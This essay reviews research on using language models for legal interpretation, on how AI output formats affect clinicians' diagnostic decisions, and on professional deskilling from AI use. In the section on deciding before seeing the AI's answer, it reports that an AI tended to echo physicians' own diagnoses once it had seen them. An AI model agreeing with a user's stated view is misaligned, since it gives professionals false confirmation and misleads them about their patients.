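GPT-5 also remained consistent when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. Other researchers have found models' legal answers far less stable. In their literature review, Posner and Saran describe how Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win each of a series of disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the cases, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. Choi found, as did Waldon and colleagues, that slight changes in phrasing could produce markedly different answers.

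The difference may partly reflect progress, since those models are older than GPT-5. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases were also harder, because they came from appeals in which the judges had disagreed, while Klerman and Spamann designed theirs to have one correct answer. Perfect consistency on a case designed that way is weak evidence of consistency on cases where appeal judges disagree, which are the ones a judge would most want help with.

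A judge ought to respond to good arguments, so a changed answer isn't always a fault. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who never changes position is a bad judge, and so is one who always agrees with the more skilful advocate. In their test, models of varying skill argue each side of 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and another model decides. These questions have no agreed answer, so the researchers can't score the rulings as right or wrong. They instead measure how far the ruling depends on which advocate argued which side. If it depends heavily on that, the richer party could win by paying for a better advocate, as can happen in human courts.

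Instability in a model's answers could even be useful if judges saw it. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman observe that an ordinary chat window shows one answer and hides the variation. They recommend software that runs a question many times and displays the results side by side. A judge who saw a model choose each reading of "carries" about half the time would at least know not to rely on any single reply. However, the split would describe only the model's behaviour, not how many judges or citizens favour each reading. Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, when their own doubt makes them most willing to rely on it and the model is more likely to fail.

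### What ordinary people mean by a word

The most serious proposal for using language models in interpretation is that judges consult them about the ordinary meaning of words, while still deciding cases themselves. Many American judges are textualists, who read a law according to what its words would have conveyed to ordinary readers when it was written. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the dictionaries unhelpful. A definition that requires landscaping to improve a garden's looks, for example, would exclude levelling a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and thought of as landscaping. He asked chatbots, although the result of the case didn't depend on the answer, and suggested in a separate opinion that other judges consider doing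 the same.

There are good arguments for letting judges consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words. A judge's intuition reflects how one highly educated lawyer uses language, and a judge who relies on dictionaries can pick whichever definition suits. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025), which opposes the proposal, describes a Florida judge who struck down a rule requiring masks on public transport after choosing a definition of "sanitation" that covered cleaning things but not keeping them clean. Language models have learned from a vast amount of everyday writing, take account of context and cost very little to use. Some evidence suggests that they also track popular usage. Hart used a rule against vehicles in the park to show that rules leave borderline cases open. When researchers asked models about this rule, the answers correlated significantly with 2,800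 English speakers' judgments of which objects count as vehicles.

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein reply in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the method has to pass two tests and has so far passed neither. It has to be reliable, but when they re-examined published examples, small changes to the model, its settings or the question could alter the outcome of a case. It also has to measure the right thing. A survey asking shoppers the temperature of the sun could be perfectly reliable and still reveal only what shoppers believe. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford similarly objects to treating a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English". Companies train and tune these systems to give a certain kind of reply, so their replies don't simply record how people speak.

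Newsom acknowledged that models can invent answers, that they miss speech that never reaches the internet, and that parties may try to manipulate them. In a later case he put his question to several models repeatedly and looked for what the answers had in common. That helps with reliability but not with the second test. Grimmelmann and colleagues think the gaps may not be permanent. Courts already accept consumer surveys in trademark disputes, and they discuss what it would take for courts to accept language models in a similar way.

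Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could predict exactly what ordinary people think a word means, its prediction would not settle what the law requires. Somebody would still have to decide what to ask and how much context to include. If a model correctly predicted that 60% of people would say a driver "carries" a gun locked in the glove compartment, the judge would have a useful fact about English. But the judge would still have to decide whether 60% is enough to add years to a sentence, and whether to ask people about the word alone or about the word in a law meant to deter armed drug dealing. Pruss and Allen also question why the public's impression of a word should have any authority, since legislatures make statutes and nobody elected the people whose writing trained the model.

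Textualists would reply that people can obey only laws they understand, so a criminal statute should arguably mean what its readers take it to mean. A judge who departs from that meaning would then need a justification. On this view, 90% agreement that a locked gun isn't "carried" would be a strong reason not to lengthen the sentence, but 60% agreement would mostly show that the word is unclear.

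## How an AI's answer, stated doubt or silence changes a professional's decision

An AI might give a judge a percentage, or give a doctor a diagnosis or a message that it is leaving the question open. Its effect on their decisions depends partly on how they respond to the form of its output. Researchers have studied this mostly with doctors, using written cases so that they can change what the AI shows and keep the patient the same.

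### Wrong answers

People tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, a habit known as automation bias. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians from 13 US states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused each patient's breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from models the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

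One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heatmap highlighted signs of age such as thin bones. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a doctor who could read the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction. Yet accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps, compared with 11.3 without them, and this small difference could be due to chance. Nearly 67% of the clinicians hadn't known that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

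These results allow a rough estimate of how often a system can be badly wrong before it does more harm than good. If a share $x$ of its predictions is biased, the gains and losses cancel when

$$2.9(1-x) = 11.3x$$

which gives $x \approx 0.20$. A hospital using such a model would lose accuracy overall if more than about one prediction in five had this kind of bias. The estimate assumes that clinicians respond in the same way however common the bad predictions are. They might not, since people who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one.

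Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included this training. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult or ignore a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%.

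*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that affects the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead, citing an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians had never received.

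Only half of the recommendations contained errors, so the physicians' scores on the cases with errors probably fell by about twice the average drop. A good current model would make far fewer mistakes than three in six, so the trial measures the harm of bad recommendations rather than the average effect of using AI. All the physicians had taken the course and could consult the AI, so the trial can't show how much the course helped or whether the benefit of the good recommendations outweighed the harm of the bad ones.

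### Silence

Researchers usually use simulations to test AI systems that withhold doubtful answers. These simulations assume that a doctor who gets no answer will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues checked that assumption in their later experiment with 259 clinicians from nine states.

Each clinician treated three breathless patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw a score for every disease. The other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores the researchers withheld. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect system. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so the experiment tested withholding under more favorable conditions than a hospital would offer.

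The table covers only the diseases for which the researchers had marked the prediction as one to withhold:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment, when the patient did not have the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, when the patient had the disease | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought needless treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. The gap in overall accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% probably isn't. Missed treatment may also be the worse mistake for these diseases. A doctor who thinks a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics would not accept 11 more missed treatments per 100 sick patients with no benefit in return.

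Before they could continue, the clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why the message still wasn't neutral. Suppose the screen gives pneumonia a score of 85 and COPD a score of 20, and shows the message beside heart failure. A doctor may think the system found no heart failure, because people expect an alarm when there is something to find. Or the high score may bring pneumonia to mind so readily that it seems to explain the whole case, an effect psychologists call availability bias. The experiment did not test either explanation.

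If availability bias is the cause, the problem comes from withholding only some of the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues cite a conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either the whole prediction or none of it, and there deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A hospital might therefore do better if its AI withheld all three of a patient's disease predictions rather than just one. But the doctor would then also lose the predictions the system was likely to get right.

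Experience with decision support tools may help too. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, missed treatment rose by only 2 points when the AI deferred, compared with 13 points among the 181 who hadn't. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, lost 18 points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions and regained 13 when the AI deferred, while physicians lost 10 and regained only 2.

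These results imply that designers of learning-to-defer systems need the error rate of doctors who have just read that the AI is deferring to them. Using the error rate of doctors working alone would make deferral look safer than it is.

### Confidence ratings

Many professionals want AI to express doubt. In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI errors that sound confident. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are easier to catch, partly because of "the uncertainty in their voice".

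A confidence rating alone doesn't protect professionals from an AI's wrong answers. The rating has to be low when the answer is wrong, and the reader has to notice that it is low. In the deferral experiment, wrong scores misled the clinicians. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study became no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's probabilities.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) met both conditions fairly well. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating for each recommendation and a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

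The ratings were averages from three other language models, so they gave the physicians a second opinion in the form of a number. This may work less well outside the experiment, because models can miss the same errors, and a mistake that one model makes by itself may be harder for the others to detect than one a researcher has planted. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

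A more elaborate display can be harder to use. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 ward managers and nurses at a hospital a 30-day forecast of a ward's care needs and staff absences. One version showed the most likely value as a line. Another added a shaded band of possible values, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain.

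Participants often misread the band. When the researchers asked for the most uncertain day, some picked the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even though a note explained how to read it. Their average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.28 and 0.50 on questions about uncertainty and about 0.95 on finding days when the schedule needed changing. The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Of 44 comments about the display, 23 were negative and 5 positive.

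A ward manager needs to know whether to call in another nurse, and one participant reasonably asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning spare staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend simpler signals such as colour-coded risk categories and written warnings, similar to the traffic light in the Pakistani trial.

The lower confidence wasn't necessarily a bad result. Confidence had no clear relationship with how well participants did, so some of them may have been too sure of themselves without the band. But they found the days that needed action about equally well with and without it. The study was small, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks.

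### Lists of options

An AI can show uncertainty by how many possible answers it lists. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this on members of the public, who had to name objects photographed from odd angles, identify the emotion in online comments or say what kind of thing a name referred to. Participants either had no help, saw the model's three best answers every time, or saw a prediction set that was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers built both kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often.

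In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the prediction sets than with lists of three. The sets for photographs averaged 1.68 entries. Participants could tell from a one-entry set that the model's confidence was fairly high, while a list of three looked the same at any level of confidence. People weren't always faster with the lists than without help.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had less success with lists. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group had no AI, and the others got one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

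- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short reason
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons

Step-by-step reasons from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group. A diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still followed that suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% or less for the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diseases.

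That is plausible, but GPT-4's accuracy varied with the form of its answer. It was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasons, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first entry. There were 20 cases, so the figures for wrong advice rest on four, five and seven cases respectively. When the researchers looked only at cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every form, the advantage of step-by-step reasons over the list disappeared, though another analysis that corrected for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasons.

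The radiologists' list always had five entries, so its length didn't indicate how uncertain GPT-4 was. A list with one entry for an obvious fracture and six for a puzzling shadow might have worked better, but radiologists didn't get a list like this in either experiment.

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) go further and propose requiring the expert to choose from the list. Experts would then not have to work out when to trust the AI, and designers could control how often it misled them. In simulations based partly on real people's answers, the method greatly reduced errors. But it prevents experts from giving a correct answer that isn't on the list, such as abuse at home when the system lists only medical causes of headaches. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances,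 but suspecting abuse is part of a family doctor's ordinary work.

### Reasons and questions

An AI can also provide reasons without giving an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against any option the user wants to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with systems that "recommend and defend". For a suspicious patch of skin, an evaluative system would rule out the unlikely conditions, then show the evidence for and against each plausible diagnosis, including melanoma, and the doctor would choose between them.

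Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system with a measure called weight of evidence. For a finding $x$ and a hypothesis $h$, it is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose fever is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients, and swollen ankles are half as common. Fever then has a weight of $\log 3$, which counts for pneumonia, and swollen ankles have a weight of $\log \frac{1}{2}$, which counts against it. If the findings are independent, their weights add up to $\log 1.5$, so together the findings raise the odds of pneumonia by half. A doctor can discount evidence that the system weights too heavily, such as thick hair in a photograph of skin.

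Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. People who saw the evidence for all three options did better than people who saw a recommendation with its supporting evidence. They followed wrong predictions less often but departed from right ones slightly more often.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Participants estimated whether each of four people earned more than the median income, and those with evaluative AI did no better than the other groups. They had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against, and they engaged with it only superficially, even with a bonus at stake. Le's participants were shown the evidence directly, which may explain part of the difference. A busy doctor may be no keener to press the buttons than Kornowicz's participants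 were.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that phrased its explanations as questions. Its 204 participants judged whether the reasoning behind socially divisive statements was logically valid. People who got a question about the reasoning were better at spotting flawed statements than people who read an explanation of the flaw.

Bihorac reports a more recent test, with medical students in China, that comes closer to professional work. Fan and colleagues gave some students an AI that answered on request and others an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers took the tools away, 24.6% of the students who had started with questions solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start. Only 9% of the students who had worked without any AI solved it, so the questions seem to have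 helped by more than withholding the answer.

This gives some support to Delacroix and colleagues, who want AI to prompt a family doctor to think about a patient's home life. But the students' result comes from a single case, and the analysis did not include 107 of the 496 students who started. It also measures what the students had learned, not what they would have noticed in a patient while the AI was asking questions. The case had a right answer, unlike the decision whether to record a suspicion of abuse.

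### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People may also be less likely to follow an AI's wrong answer if they have already given their own. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. According to Kornowicz, these designs made people rely less on wrong recommendations but did not improve overall performance.

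The likely reason is that someone who has committed to an answer also resists good advice. Le and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice made less use of that advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software helped doctors who had not yet formed a view but made little difference to those who had.

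Bihorac reports two experiments from 2026 in which physicians did not clearly benefit from giving their own judgment before the AI gave its. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians listen to recorded heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not make them more accurate overall. Everett and colleagues gave written cases to 70 US physicians, who averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance.

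Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' diagnoses influence the AI's in turn. The AI's answer included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get agreement that is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. The AI's opinion works as a check only if the doctor asks for it without revealing the diagnosis.

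### Judging separately

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a doctor and an AI each decide whether, say, a mole is cancerous without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second doctor decides.

Write $p_H$ for each doctor's accuracy and $p_{AI}$ for the AI's. If their mistakes are independent, the method is right with probability

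$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H^2(1-p_{AI}) + p_H\,p_{AI}(1-p_H)$$

The final decision is right when the first doctor and the AI are both right, when both doctors are right and the AI is wrong, or when the first doctor is wrong and the AI and the second doctor are right. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, the final decision would be right 91.2% of the time. The first doctor and the AI would disagree in 29% of cases, and the clinic would need the second doctor for those.

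In practice, people and AI often find the same cases hard, so the gain is smaller. Berger and colleagues took more than 41,000 decisions from earlier studies on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and rearrest. They combined the answers of people who had worked without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received its advice. Combining separate answers did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. For specialists diagnosing skin cancer, this method added about 3 points, while explaining the AI's advice to them added nothing.

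The advantage of separate judging over advice comes from how each method handles disagreement. When the AI was right and an advised person disagreed with it, the person switched 34% of the time. A second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer sided with it in 71% of such cases. But when the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. Separate judging was 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. On those figures, separate judging would remain the better method until the AI was wrong in nearly half of cases, and the AI in these datasets was wrong in 23%.

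The method needs people who are good at the task. When participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better to follow its advice more often. The second person also costs money, and the datasets had disagreements in 22% to 49% of cases. A hospital could save its senior doctors for this role, because Berger and colleagues found that a strong performer makes a large difference there.

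Nobody in these datasets knew they were breaking a tie. In a hospital, a second doctor who was sent only disputed cases would probably realise that a colleague and the AI had disagreed on them. The message "the model defers to you" changed how clinicians treated patients, and knowing that a case is disputed could do the same. A hospital could avoid this by also sending the second doctor some cases on which the colleague and the AI had agreed, but that doctor would then have more cases to read.

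### What each form gains and costs

| What the professional gets | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | A small rise in accuracy when the AI is reliable | A fall of 11 points or more in trials with biased or planted errors |
| Silence on doubtful points | Less needless treatment than with a wrong answer | More missed treatment than with no AI |
| A confidence rating | 7.6 points in a trial with planted errors | No help if the rating is high when the AI is wrong |
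| A range drawn on a chart | A reason to plan for more than one outcome | Misreading and lower confidence |
| A list of options | Better decisions by laypeople when its length reflects doubt | A risk that experts settle on the first entry |
| Reasons or evidence | 12.2 points for radiologists with step-by-step reasons | More to read, which people often skim |
| A question | Better reasoning by students a week later | Little evidence on practising professionals |
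| The AI's answer after their own | Less reliance on wrong advice | Less use of good advice |
| A separate judgment to compare | 4.45 points more than advice | A second person in a fifth to a half of cases |

The gains in the table can't be ranked by size, because the tasks differed and the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong. Time and staff also limit the choice. A hospital can arrange separate judgments for mammograms, which can wait until a second radiologist is free. A doctor with a breathless patient at 3 a.m. may have nobody else to ask, so a clear warning on a doubtful prediction would be more practical. If the system withholds the prediction, it should at least display a reminder that the patient may still have the disease.

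Nearly all of these experiments scored people against a right answer, so they can't show which form would help a judge interpret "carries". If two judges outvoted an AI, the vote would produce a ruling but no reason for it. The experiments are relevant to Delacroix and colleagues' claim that the form of an output changes what a professional looks at. Clinicians seem to have given less thought to a disease when the system showed scores only for other diseases. In the nurse-scheduling study, eye-tracking glasses showed that participants spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule itself when the AI gave reasons for its suggestions. They accepted about as many suggestions as they did without the reasons.

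Reasons in plain words drew attention away from the schedule, so the effect isn't limited to numbers. An open question could also draw attention away from other things. For example, a question about family life might help a doctor notice signs of abuse, but it might also make the same doctor slower to notice that a patient's headaches have a physical cause.

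## Whether professionals lose skill when AI settles cases for them

Most experiments on how AI's output changes decisions lasted an hour or two, but professionals who use AI for years may also get worse at the work they hand over to it, an effect researchers call deskilling. In a survey of US health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

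Delacroix and colleagues fear that professionals will lose the ability to read a situation, so they want AI to leave matters of interpretation to professionals. Emanuel and colleagues also expect doctors to lose skill, but they take this as a reason to think that doctors' checks on AI will soon be of little use.

The first conclusion assumes that professionals will still need the skill, and that keeping it is worth more than any better answers AI could give. Old skills sometimes stop mattering. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

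The second conclusion assumes that the loss lasts and that AI will rarely need checking. If a new virus or a new scanner makes a hospital's AI unreliable, the hospital can't easily rely on its doctors instead if they have lost the skill. The hospital also partly causes the loss, since it chooses how its doctors use AI. If the loss is small, or a little practice restores the skill, neither conclusion follows.

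### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

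Before they had AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than their later rate without it but no better than their rate before they had it.

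Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when AI is off, AI helps overall as long as it is off in fewer than 57% of procedures. But the researchers suspect that the doctors who worked without AI in those trials had also lost skill by using it at other times. If that explained 6 of the 8.1 points, the true gain would be 2.1 points, and AI would help overall only if it was off in fewer than 26% of procedures.

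Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection fell furthest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, 39.7%. If that rate was partly luck, it would probably have fallen anyway.

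*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas per patient nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weak, because adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result, though the study was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 patients. If the endoscopists did lose skill, they may have become worse mainly at finding less dangerous growths.

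In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the endoscopists had shifted their effort, for instance from watching every frame to exposing more of the bowel wall. That should have raised detection when the AI was on, but detection with AI was no higher than it had been before AI was introduced. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

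### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
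| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse once they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish endoscopists may have been temporary, because they were still using AI on other days.

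A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of a hospital's examination rooms for three years, so examinations with and without AI continued side by side, as in Poland. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who were good at the start improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and that its team included developers of the AI.

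The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The margin of error for that group still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. That group also had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss.

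A large and lasting loss among experienced endoscopists therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller or temporary one is possible. Evidence from other specialties is even scarcer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, reports no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession.

### Radiologists who reject fewer alerts

In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of lung clots, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned from patients' later outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have started accepting flags without looking closely, which would be automation bias. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid missed clots and lawsuits, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham's paper.

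Separating learning from automation bias requires knowing which flags were right. Suppose that in each year the AI raises 100 flags, of which 88 are real clots and 12 are false alarms:

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | All rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Year two, after learning | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Year two, with automation bias | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Radiologists who had learned would make no mistakes in year two. Radiologists who had only become more trusting would miss 7 real clots and accept 7 false alarms, a total of 14 mistakes, still fewer than the 18 they made in year one. Rising accuracy therefore wouldn't rule out automation bias, so researchers need to count missed clots and accepted false alarms separately.

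A hospital could do this by asking specialists to reread a random sample of flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI's output or the original report. It should follow the same radiologists throughout, since staff change. Follow-up scans are a poor substitute. When patients returned within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was a clot in 31% of cases and that there was none in 65%, but clots can form or dissolve between scans.

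Researchers can also choose cases that they know the AI gets wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Neither method would show whether radiologists had lost skill, because someone who defers to AI may still read well without it. To measure that, the hospital would need scans that the same radiologists read without AI, before and after they got used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and two co-authors plan to use the hospitals' different adoption dates to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill. At least some radiologists seem to have kept their independence. The most sceptical 5% rejected at least about 65% of the flags at first and at least 30% in the second year, but that minimum was back up to about 50% by the fifth.

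### Trainees

Trainees may never learn a skill if AI does the work for them. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical trainee surgeon for whom AI classifies a complex fracture and suggests a treatment plan before the trainee has proposed either. The trainee could become good at checking AI's answers without learning to classify fractures or plan treatment independently.

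Experiments outside medicine give this some support:

- *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better at practice problems in mathematics, then worse than other students once they had to work alone. An AI tutor that guided students through the work largely avoided the harm.
- Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants AI for 12 problems and then removed it. They went on to solve fewer problems than people who had never had it, and skipped more.
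- *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 software engineers by Shen and Tamkin. Those with AI understood the material less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively, and they saved no significant time.

These experiments measured performance soon after a short period of use, so they can't show whether the harm lasts.

A dental experiment found no harm from training with AI, but it was a weak test. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 82 students had an hour's training in judging tooth decay on X-rays, with or without AI markings. A day later, without AI, the two groups scored almost the same, 27.7 and 27.4 out of 60. Neither group scored better than it had before the training, so the ordinary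 lesson hadn't taught a measurable skill that the AI version could have undermined.

### The skill of reading a situation

The medical studies measure whether someone detects a physical finding, such as an adenoma, a clot or a decayed tooth, which a laboratory or a panel can usually confirm. A family doctor who wonders about abuse needs a different skill. The pattern of visits isn't marked on a screen, so the doctor has to notice it, think of more than one explanation and keep the patient talking. None of these studies measured whether AI weakens that skill.

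Researchers could test for this loss of skill by randomly assigning medical practices to a year with an AI that names the most likely explanation for each patient's complaints, an AI that only asks questions, or no AI. Before and after that year, each doctor would see several actors playing patients, without help from AI. Some scripts would hint at abuse, some would hint at money trouble, and others would contain nothing unusual, so that doctors would gain no credit for suspecting abuse everywhere. Raters who didn't know which AI a doctor had used would count the hints the doctor followed up and the explanations the doctor could defend, but wouldn't score whether the doctor recorded a suspicion.

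In a similar test, judges could write the best argument for each reading of "carries", without AI, at the start and end of the year. Other lawyers could then compare the two sets of arguments without knowing which came first. Judges who had come to rely on AI might still choose defensible readings but argue the other side less well.

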